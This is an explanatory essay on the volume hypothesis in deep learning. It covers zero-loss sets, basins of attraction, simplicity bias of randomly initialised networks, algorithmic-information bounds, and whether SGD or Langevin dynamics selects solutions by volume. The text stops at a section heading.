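# Can parameter-space volume predict which algorithm a neural network learns?

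## What volume, basin and mechanism mean for a trained network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Often many settings of the weights match the examples equally well but can give very different outputs for other inputs, so something besides the examples must determine which setting training reaches. One proposed explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among solutions that fit equally well, training tends to find those that take up more of the space of possible weights. Researchers have proposed stronger and weaker versions of it, mostly to explain what trained networks output. This leaves open whether it also explains how they compute those outputs, since two networks can compute the same outputs in different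 ways.

### Loss, gradient descent and the freedom they leave

The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. When the outputs are numbers, a common choice is the sum of squared errors, which is zero exactly when every output is correct. When the task is to predict labels, the usual choice is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This average can approach zero but never reaches it, so "zero loss" on a labelling task generally means that the loss is below some small cutoff or that the network labels every training example correctly.

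Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and each step moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the current batch)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A run has to start somewhere, and initialisation is the random draw of the starting weights, usually from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the batches. Two runs with the same seed ought to be identical. In practice, as Ly and Gong (2025) point out in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, the computing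 hardware can add small variations of its own, and seemingly identical runs on graphics processors can end in networks with noticeably different predictions.

Researchers call a network overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples. Suppose a network with two weights, w and b, outputs wx + b and is trained on one example, in which input 1 should produce 6. Every pair with w + b = 6 has zero loss, and these pairs form a line in the plane of possible weights. They all give the same output at input 1 but different outputs at every other input. At input 2, for instance, the pair (6, 0) gives 12 and the pair (0, 6) gives 6.

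Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved the general version. If a network has n weights and is trained on d examples that each have a single number as the target, with n > d, the set of zero-loss weights is generically a smooth surface of dimension n − d, because each example removes one dimension. The proof assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its weights. A separate argument shows that zero-loss weights exist if the last hidden layer has at least d neurons. (A hidden layer is a row of computing units, called neurons, between input and output.) *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) reaches a similar result by constructing zero-loss weights explicitly, with free choices left in the later layers. These results do not automatically apply to every network. For example,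 a language model trained on far more words than it has weights would not meet the condition n > d if each word counts as an example.

A zero-loss set that is generically smooth can still have singular points for particular targets. Suppose the two-weight network outputs w₂·w₁·x instead, and input 1 should produce 0. The zero-loss set is then the two lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, and it is not smooth at the origin, where they cross. Changing the target from 0 to 0.001 removes the crossing. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows that such singular points are absent for almost every choice of targets. This doesn't rule them out for real training targets, such as labels or arithmetic tables, which are highly structured rather than random.

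Models that fit their training data equally well can differ greatly in accuracy on new data. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier with 269,722 weights on 50,000 images. It fitted them perfectly and labelled 92% of unseen images correctly. A linear model with slightly more weights also fitted them perfectly but labelled only 49% of unseen images correctly. A more telling experiment used a single architecture, trained on photographs of house numbers. Ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy and 97.1% test accuracy. From the same initial weights, training with an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of images also reached 100% training accuracy, but only 28.2% test accuracy. The architecture therefore has solutions that generalize badly, but the experiment doesn't explain why ordinary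 training found a better one.

### Same weights, same function, same mechanism

Two networks can be the same at three levels. The strictest is equal weights, number for number. The next is equal function, meaning the same output for every input. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes, and it sends many settings to the same function. For example, in the network w₂·w₁·x, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute 6x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the general causes. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function, so a layer of 100 neurons has 100! (about 10¹⁵⁸) orderings that compute the same function. With some common kinds of neuron, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones also leaves the function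 unchanged.

Whether two networks compute the same function depends on which inputs are compared. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) defines equality relative to a stated set of inputs, and experimenters often choose a small set. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) treat two networks that fit the training set as computing the same function if they give the same labels on a particular test set. This makes it possible to count functions, but it also groups together networks that would label a new image differently.

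The third level is mechanism, which multiplication by hand can illustrate. To multiply 13 by 24, a pupil doing long multiplication splits 24 into 20 and 4, then adds 260 and 52 to get 312. A pupil using an older method needs only halving, doubling and adding. This pupil halves 13 repeatedly, dropping remainders (13, 6, 3, 1), doubles 24 alongside (24, 48, 96, 192), and adds the doubled numbers beside odd ones to get 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. The two methods give the same product for every pair of whole numbers, so the working can show which one a pupil used, but the answers alone can't. Changing the 96 just before the final addition would change the second pupil's answer, while the first pupil's working contains no 96 to change.

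A network's mechanism, or algorithm, is the sequence of internal computations that produces its outputs, and a circuit is the particular set of neurons and connections that carries it out. Researchers look for both by altering internal activity and watching the output. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen hidden units with activity from a different input, and searched for the smallest set of units whose replacement made the output follow the substituted activity more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. These results show that the networks have different circuits but not that they have different algorithms,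 since the same method could be spread over two units or over four.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, came closer to the multiplication case by writing the algorithms themselves. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their hand-coded networks sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, and used the variants' internal activity to score how hard any two programs were to tell apart, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting programs. Whether the four sorting programs are one mechanism or four depends on the level of detail. The same is true in multiplication, where both pupils split one factor into parts and add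 up partial products.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched for explanations of a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two incompatible candidate algorithms both passed a standard intervention test perfectly, each at several places in the network. A claim that volume predicts mechanism is therefore only as definite as the level of description and the test it specifies. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, use the term more loosely, calling two networks mechanistically similar when they ignore the same changes to their inputs. Any two networks with identical outputs on every input meet this definition, so it concerns the function a network computes rather than the algorithm it uses.

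### Volume, basins and basins of attraction

The ordinary geometric volume of a low-loss region can be infinite. In the network w₂·w₁·x with target 6 at input 1, the low-loss weights form a thin strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 6. The strip narrows as it extends outward, but too slowly for its total area to be finite. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe the same problem in real networks. If a pixel is blank in every image of the dataset, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the loss, so the region extends to infinity in those directions. One remedy is to define volume as the probability that weights drawn from a stated distribution, usually the one used for initialisation, land in the region. This volume can't exceed 1, but it depends on the distribution chosen.

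"Volume" can refer to the volume of a basin or of a basin of attraction. A basin is a region of low-loss weights around a solution. A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution, and most of those weights may have a high loss.

Under these definitions, a solution can occupy most of the low-loss volume even though gradient descent usually finds a different one. For example, a network with a single weight, which can lie anywhere on a line of length 1, could have two solutions, A and B, that fit the training set but compute different functions. A has a low-loss stretch of length 0.05, which gradient descent reaches from a stretch of length 0.8. B has a low-loss stretch of length 0.15, which gradient descent reaches from a stretch of length 0.2. (Each low-loss stretch lies inside its own attraction stretch, because small downhill steps never climb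 out.) If we pick points on the line at random and keep only those with low loss, 75% of them belong to B (0.15 out of 0.20). If we instead start gradient descent at a random point, it ends at A 80% of the time. The volume hypothesis requires that, in real networks, a solution's share of low-loss volume at least roughly match its share of training runs.

Much of the research describes this comparison in terms of probability. A prior is a probability distribution fixed before any training data are seen. For a network, the prior P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f. On the line, it is 0.05 for A's function and 0.15 for B's. A posterior is the prior with the functions that don't fit the data removed, scaled up so that the remaining probabilities sum to 1. For a network, the posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit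 the training set S. On the line, it is 0.25 for A's function and 0.75 for B's.

The probability of every function that fits is scaled up by the same factor, so any preference among them in the posterior comes from the prior. This matters because random weights favour simple functions. The counterpart for training is P_OPT(f|S), the probability that a given optimiser, started from random weights, ends at f. On the line, it is 0.8 for A's function and 0.2 for B's. Mingard and colleagues describe P_OPT as a measure of the size of f's basin of attraction, so comparing it with P_B is a way to test whether real networks resemble the line.

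Papers on the subject do not always distinguish the two regions. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, define the basin of attraction correctly and conjecture that good solutions have overwhelmingly larger ones. As direct support, they trained two networks from four kinds of initialisation, six runs each, and every run ended at a good solution. But they compared good solutions with bad ones using the curvature of the loss at the solution, which describes the low-loss basin, not the basin of attraction. Huang and colleagues measured the volume of nearby weights with a loss below 0.1, found far more of it around good solutions, and inferred that a random search would more likely land in a good solution's "attraction basin". On the line, either measurement would point to B. Huang and colleagues did list identifying attraction basins as an open question.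 The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because Scherlis and Belrose use "basin" for the whole region that flows towards a solution and "neighborhood" for the low-loss part.

*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) studies a system outside machine learning, a ring of n oscillators, each pulled towards the phases of its two neighbours. The system moves downhill on an energy surface, as gradient descent does on the loss, and settles into one of many stable patterns, each labelled by q, the number of full turns the phases make around the ring. Groisman proved that as n grows, the region close to a pattern becomes a vanishing share of its basin of attraction. Nearly all of the rest lies in long tentacles that extend through the whole space. An earlier team had sampled near each pattern and concluded that the basins shrink as exp(−k|q|), but they actually shrink as exp(−kq²). Groisman mentions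 neural networks as another system where outcomes depend on basins of attraction, but the proof does not cover them.

For networks, the evidence comes from simulation. Ly and Gong trained a grid of image classifiers from closely spaced starting points and sorted the results by which neurons in the last hidden layer had gone dead. They counted 1,772 different outcomes, thoroughly intermixed, and found more intermixing when they magnified the map. The tidy stretches on the line are therefore a simplification, and one cannot determine a solution's basin of attraction by looking only near the solution. However, these outcomes differ in their weights, and some of them could still compute the same function.

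The volume hypothesis therefore raises two questions. Does the share of random weight settings that compute a function predict how often training produces that function? And when several mechanisms compute the same function, does the share that implements each mechanism predict which one the trained network will use?

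## How random weights favour simple functions

The probability P(f) that a network with random weights computes the function f is an integral over all settings of the weights:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] · p(θ) dθ

Here θ is a complete setting of the weights, N(θ) is the function the network then computes, and p(θ) is the density of the initialisation distribution. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The integral gives the total probability of the settings that compute f, whatever mechanism they use. In many networks P(f) varies enormously between functions, and functions with a high P(f) tend to be simple. P(f) is uneven even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

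### A threshold unit worked by hand

A threshold unit with two inputs outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and the two weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero. The input (0, 0) always gives 0, so functions can differ only on the other three inputs, where the outputs depend on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂.

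| Outputs on (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Function | Weights that compute it | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | OR | both positive | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | copy x₁ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 1 | copy x₂ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 |
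| 0, 1, 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 |
| 1, 1, 0 | XOR (exactly one input is 1) | none | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | AND | none | 0 |

The unit cannot compute XOR, which would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive, or AND, which would need two weights that are not positive but have a positive sum. These two labellings therefore have probability 0, while the two constant labellings each have probability 1/4, twice what they would have if all eight were equally likely. Adding a threshold term b, so that the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, makes AND possible (for example with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5), but XOR still requires a hidden layer.

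Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this pattern in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. Take a threshold unit with n inputs and no threshold term, and let t be the number of input patterns it labels 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, then t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof first fixes the sizes of the weights, then chooses their signs. The 2ⁿ choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t. In the two-input unit with w₁ larger in size, the signs (+, +), (+, −), (−, +) and (−, −) give t = 3, 2, 1 and 0.

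Some functions are then more likely than others because the number of functions varies with t. With seven inputs, every value of t has probability 1/128. Only one function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, so their average probability is 1/896. Far more functions have each value of t near 64, so their average probability is much lower. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's outputs divide between 0 and 1. Entropy is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

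They also proved that in infinitely wide networks without threshold terms, adding a layer of ReLU neurons never raises the average entropy. (A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise.) In their simulations of very deep networks, the two constant functions took up nearly all the probability. The bias towards low entropy disappears for a single threshold unit without a threshold term if the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Opposite inputs then get opposite labels, so the unit always labels exactly half of the inputs 1, which gives the highest possible entropy. Adding layers or a threshold term restores the bias.

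### Sampling a network with seven inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) by drawing random weights for a network, recording which function resulted, and counting repeats. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. They drew 10¹⁰ samples from one weight distribution and 10⁷ from each of several others.

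Some functions came up repeatedly in 10¹⁰ draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would be below one in 10¹⁸. The probabilities closely followed P = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), where r is a function's rank by frequency. This gives about 1.1% for the most common function. Switching between bell-shaped and uniform weight distributions made very little difference.

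Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated. A sample of 10¹⁰ is too small to detect probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰, so about 30 of the 39 orders depend on the formula holding for functions that no one has ever sampled.

Each function was written as a string of its 128 outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs, and its simplicity was measured by how well the string compresses. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts a string into pieces from left to right, starting a new piece whenever it reaches a pattern that has not appeared before. A repetitive string such as 010101… produces fewer pieces than an irregular one. The score is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. Constant strings are assigned a score of 7.

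In 10⁸ draws of random weights, every high-probability function had a low Lempel-Ziv score. The plot leaves out functions that came up only once, because their true probability may be far below 10⁻⁸. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found the same relationship in the threshold unit with seven inputs, and a stronger one after adding a hidden layer of 64 neurons.

Counting how often random weights produce the same function is impractical for networks of practical size. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore took 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, labelled them with a four-layer image network at 250 random settings of its weights, and estimated the probability of each labelling using an approximation based on infinitely wide networks. More probable labellings were again simpler, this time measured by how often similar images got different labels. This supports the Boolean result, but more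 weakly, because the experiment used few draws and calculated the probabilities instead of counting repeats.

### The bound from algorithmic information theory

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this pattern because of a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. Researchers had already tested that result on systems such as the map from an RNA sequence to its folded structure. Applied to networks, it takes the form

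P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) − b)

where K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. In the original theory K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's string of outputs.

If random weights are likely to produce a function, that function must have a short description, as long as the network itself has one. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, because the probabilities sum to 1, so a ten-bit number is enough to pick any one of them from a list. A program can contain a description of the network, calculate the probability P(f) of every function f, rank the functions from most to least probable, and print the one with the chosen number. This program is a description of that function, and its length is ten bits plus a constant c for the network and the ranking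 procedure. In general, K(f), the length of the shortest program that prints f, is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a string would mean ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. Experimenters therefore replace K with a proxy such as the Lempel-Ziv score, which can badly overestimate it. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a compression algorithm finds almost no pattern in them. The constants a and b then have to correct for the difference between the proxy and K, and nothing guarantees that they can.

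The constant c is also a serious problem for small networks. A function of seven binary inputs needs at most about 128 bits to write out in full. If describing the network and the ranking procedure takes more than 128 bits, which is plausible, the bound permits any probability. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out that the rigorous result requires true Kolmogorov complexity and a large enough K(f). They say that theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works so well for small systems when a proxy replaces K(f). The sampling results are therefore better evidence for simplicity bias in these networks than the theorem is.

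The bound also does not prove that a network is biased. A network that computed all 2¹²⁸ functions with equal probability would satisfy it too, since 2⁻¹²⁸ is within the bound for even the most complex function. The bound implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple.

However, a simple function isn't necessarily probable. AND has a very short description, but its probability in the two-input unit is exactly zero. Another result in the theory is that a randomly drawn function will typically lie close to the upper bound. This result describes the functions that random draws produce, so it still allows for simple functions that are almost never drawn. We therefore can't infer from a short description alone that a particular function takes up much volume.

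### Architectures without a preference for simplicity

The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, has a large effect on P(f). In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues drew random weights for networks with two continuous inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as the pixels of a greyscale image. Smooth functions give blurry images, and rapidly varying functions give images closer to static. They scored each image by the average frequency of the waves needed to reproduce it, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and how well it compressed under the Lempel-Ziv algorithm.

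With ReLU neurons, virtually every random network computed a simple function by all three measures. Making the network deeper or its weights larger barely changed this. But with tanh neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. The same happened with sine-shaped and bell-shaped activation functions. The number of neurons per layer had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made simple functions more likely in every type of network, while multiplying internal signals together had the opposite effect.

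Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward low frequencies. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias toward any of the many functions that fit the training data. Untrained language models follow a similar pattern. They gave versions of GPT-2 random weights and generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each. The standard version produced fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made them more repetitive, while tanh or sine made them less so.

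Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular architectures. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular partly because they favour simple functions, which suit most real data. This is plausible, but these designs also make training more stable, and the paper's experiments don't separate the two explanations.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

If simplicity bias helps networks generalise, weakening it should make them generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this with tanh networks because the bias of ReLU networks hardly changes with the weight distribution. A deep tanh network with large enough weights is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Their networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and the same seven binary inputs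 as before. They varied the spread of the starting weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8 and estimated P(f) from 10⁸ draws at each setting. At σ_w = 1, P(f) resembled that of a ReLU network, and the bias weakened as σ_w increased.

For each target function, the researchers then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them uniformly does no better than guessing. Networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ_w = 1 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. With σ_w = 1, the function learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the functions learned with σ_w = 8 were typically more complex.

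The σ_w = 8 networks are still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. The average probability is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even the simplest functions each have a probability of around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each complex function is less probable than that, but there are vastly more of them.

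The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Measurements at σ_w = 1 are close to this. If P(f) instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), a function with K = 50 is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times more probable than one with K = 100. But there are 2⁵⁰ times as many functions with K = 100, so as a group they are about 1,000 times more probable. A random network can therefore be much more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still almost always compute a complex function.

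Changing σ_w changes P(f), but it also changes where training starts and how large the gradients are, since a tanh neuron hardly responds to small weight changes once its output is near −1 or 1. Worse training dynamics could therefore explain some of the extra errors. To test their simplicity explanation, Mingard, Rees and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions without using gradients. They multiplied the probability of each complexity level under random weights by a measure of how well the best functions at that level fit the data. The predictions captured the main trends for both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. This supports the simplicity explanation and is early evidence that P_B and P_OPT can agree, though a rough match in complexity does not show that they favour the same functions.

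Increasing σ_w or the number of layers also made tanh networks less accurate on new images when the team trained them on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For the digits, the team confirmed that random networks with a larger σ_w computed more complex functions. These networks were too large for the prediction test, so the image results are consistent with the explanation but do not confirm it.

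### Simple by which measure?

One objection is that "simple" has no fixed meaning, so researchers could choose whichever measure happens to match P(f). Kolmogorov complexity only partly answers this objection, because its value depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the value by at most a constant, but that constant could be larger than 128 bits. The practical measures can also disagree sharply. The table compares functions of seven binary inputs on three of the measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues used. Sensitivity is the share of single-bit changes to the input that alter the output. The critical sample ratio is the share of input strings for which at least one such change alters the output.

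| Function | Entropy | Sensitivity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of all seven inputs | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Copy one input | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Parity (is the number of ones odd?) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical random function | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.99 |

The first four functions all have short descriptions. But by entropy, copying one input is as complex as a function can be, and by sensitivity, parity is more complex than a random function. (Parity is also a notoriously hard target for gradient descent.)

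Entropy alone is too crude to account for P(f). In the seven-input threshold unit, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues compared functions that label exactly half the inputs 1, which all have an entropy of 1. The seven most probable were the ones that copy a single input. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that networks learning target functions with an entropy of 1 made more errors on those with higher Lempel-Ziv scores.

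The best reply to the objection is that the main result also holds with other measures of complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their analysis with entropy, sensitivity, the critical sample ratio and the length of the shortest logical formula they could find. The most probable functions were simple by each of these measures, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of Lempel-Ziv compression. But the measures are correlated, so these results provide little evidence about functions that some measures rate as simple and others as complex.

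Teney and colleagues tested one such case with networks that received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to report whether the sum, taken modulo M, fell in the lower half of its range. The rule is equally short for every M, but a smaller M makes the answer alternate more rapidly as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers had tuned the scale of the neurons' inputs, and the faster-alternating versions needed a larger scale. On this task, ReLU networks were biased towards slowly varying functions rather than short rules. Some activation functions failed at every scale, so frequency isn't the only factor that matters.

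The volume hypothesis does not require a definition of simplicity, because researchers can estimate P(f) without deciding whether f is simple. When direct counting is impossible, complexity measures can help researchers guess which functions have a high P(f). These guesses are least reliable for functions such as parity, for which the measures give conflicting results.

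## Why gradient descent might select solutions by volume

The theoretical case for the volume hypothesis starts from Langevin dynamics, an algorithm that selects solutions by volume if it runs for long enough. Ordinary training resembles Langevin dynamics in some ways, and the argument depends on how closely.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with a set amount of random noise added at every step:

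new weights = old weights − η × gradient of (L − log p) + √(2η) × noise

Here L is the total loss over the training set, p is the prior density (for example, the initialisation distribution), and the noise is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight. If η is small, the probability density of the weights eventually becomes proportional to p · exp(−L). On a labelling task, exp(−L) is the probability that the network assigns to the full set of correct labels, so this density is the Bayesian posterior over weights. Sampling from it is like guess-and-check, except that settings that fit the training data poorly are less likely instead of being rejected outright.

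For a single weight with a flat prior, the density settles when two flows of probability cancel. The gradient moves probability downhill at a rate equal to the density times the slope of the loss L. The noise moves probability from high density to low density at a rate equal to the slope of the density. These flows cancel everywhere when the density is proportional to exp(−L). Regions with equal loss then differ only in their prior volume, so the algorithm visits them in proportion to that volume.

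The difficulty is the mixing time, which is how long it takes before the distribution of the weights no longer depends on where they started. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) notes that the time needed to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. Suppose the average loss on a ridge between two solutions is only 0.01 higher than at the solutions. With 50,000 training examples, the total loss is 500 higher, and the escape time includes a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. Scherlis and Belrose therefore accept that Langevin dynamics selects by volume in principle, but only after unrealistically long mixing. In practice, researchers use Langevin dynamics to explore the area around one solution. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that Langevin samplers recover useful local information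 in models with around 100 million weights, although no theory guarantees that they sample the whole posterior.

Barriers matter less if a path of zero-loss weights connects the solutions. Larsson (2026) studies this case in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. One example, with particular exponents filled in, is a network with two weights, x and y, and loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. Around a point on the x-axis, the loss is below a cutoff ε when |y| < √ε/x², so the low-loss strip gets wider towards the origin. The weights have more room to move there, and on average the noise pushes x towards zero at a rate of 2/|x|. The weights reach the y-axis, where the low-loss strip is far wider for small ε, and stay on it. Larsson derives a similar pull towards larger low-loss regions for a broad class of smooth losses, but leaves open whether the full process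 converges to the predicted one. The result also requires noise that is equally strong in every direction.

### SGD noise as a substitute

SGD has noise of its own, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt and colleagues asked when this noise makes SGD sample from the posterior. They assumed that the noise is normally distributed and equally strong throughout the region, that the steps are small, and that the loss near the minimum is quadratic. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature a, the weights then settle into a normal distribution with

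variance = ηc/(2Ba)

where B is the batch size and c is the variance of the gradient between single examples in that direction. The posterior variance is 1/(Na), where N is the number of training examples. The two agree if η = 2B/(Nc), so one learning rate can work for all directions only if c is the same in all of them. Otherwise each direction needs its own learning rate, inversely proportional to its noise.

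This result concerns how SGD moves around a minimum it has already reached. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail earlier, while SGD is still approaching a minimum, and that it is hard to say anything general about that phase. But that phase may determine which minimum SGD reaches.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the Bayesian account to compare minima. They approximate the posterior probability of a minimum by exp(−loss) times a factor that measures its width. For a single weight, this factor is proportional to 1/√curvature, so at equal loss, a minimum with 100 times the curvature gets a tenth of the probability. They propose that batch noise drives SGD towards minima with high posterior probability. The strength of this noise is roughly ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N is the training set size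 and B is the batch size.

To test the proposal, they trained a network with 800 hidden neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate, as the formula predicts. The experiment shows that the amount of noise affects which solution SGD finds, but not that the probability of finding a solution is proportional to its volume.

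Smith and Le acknowledge that batch noise is uneven across directions and changes with the weights. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) write in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* that the noise near a minimum is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. They argue that this helps SGD escape from narrow basins and leaves it trapped in wide ones. If they are right, SGD is more likely to end up in a wide basin than a narrow one, but the ratio of the probabilities need not match the ratio of the volumes.

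*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still uses the approximation, treating SGD as Langevin dynamics assuming that batches are much smaller than the training set and that the noise varies slowly with the weights. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) instead model late training as diffusion through a porous material, which gives a posterior adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region.

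Researchers trained many identical networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the clusters with Langevin samples. Unadjusted SGD favoured one cluster more than the sampler did, but the adjusted distribution matched the sampler's almost exactly. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the adjustment has a free scale, which they chose by how well the theory fitted the SGD results. The theory also assumes that batches are large and that training settles into a steady state.

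### The strong version and a counterexample

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strong version, training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is likely false for real networks but use it as a starting point, and they show how it fails on a quadratic loss.

A model with two weights, x and y, and loss ½x² + 2y² has curvature 1 along x and 4 along y. Both weights start at values drawn from a standard normal distribution and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. After time t, x has been multiplied by e^(−t) and y by e^(−4t). The table gives the spread (standard deviation) of each weight across many runs.

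| Distribution of the weights | Spread of x | Spread of y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient flow for time 1 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 20 |
| Gradient flow for time 2 | 0.14 | 0.0003 | 403 |
| Posterior with a flat prior | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Posterior with the standard normal prior | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

Gradient flow squeezes the steep direction far more than posterior sampling would, and the mismatch grows during training. Adding equally strong noise in both directions eventually brings the ratio to 2. But if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, c/a in Mandt and colleagues' formula is the same for x and y, and the ratio becomes 1.

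This failure occurs inside a single bowl. If all the weights near the bottom compute almost the same function, it matters little which of them training reaches. The mismatch therefore refutes the strong version, but it doesn't show that training picks the wrong function.

### Starting at zero, and getting stuck

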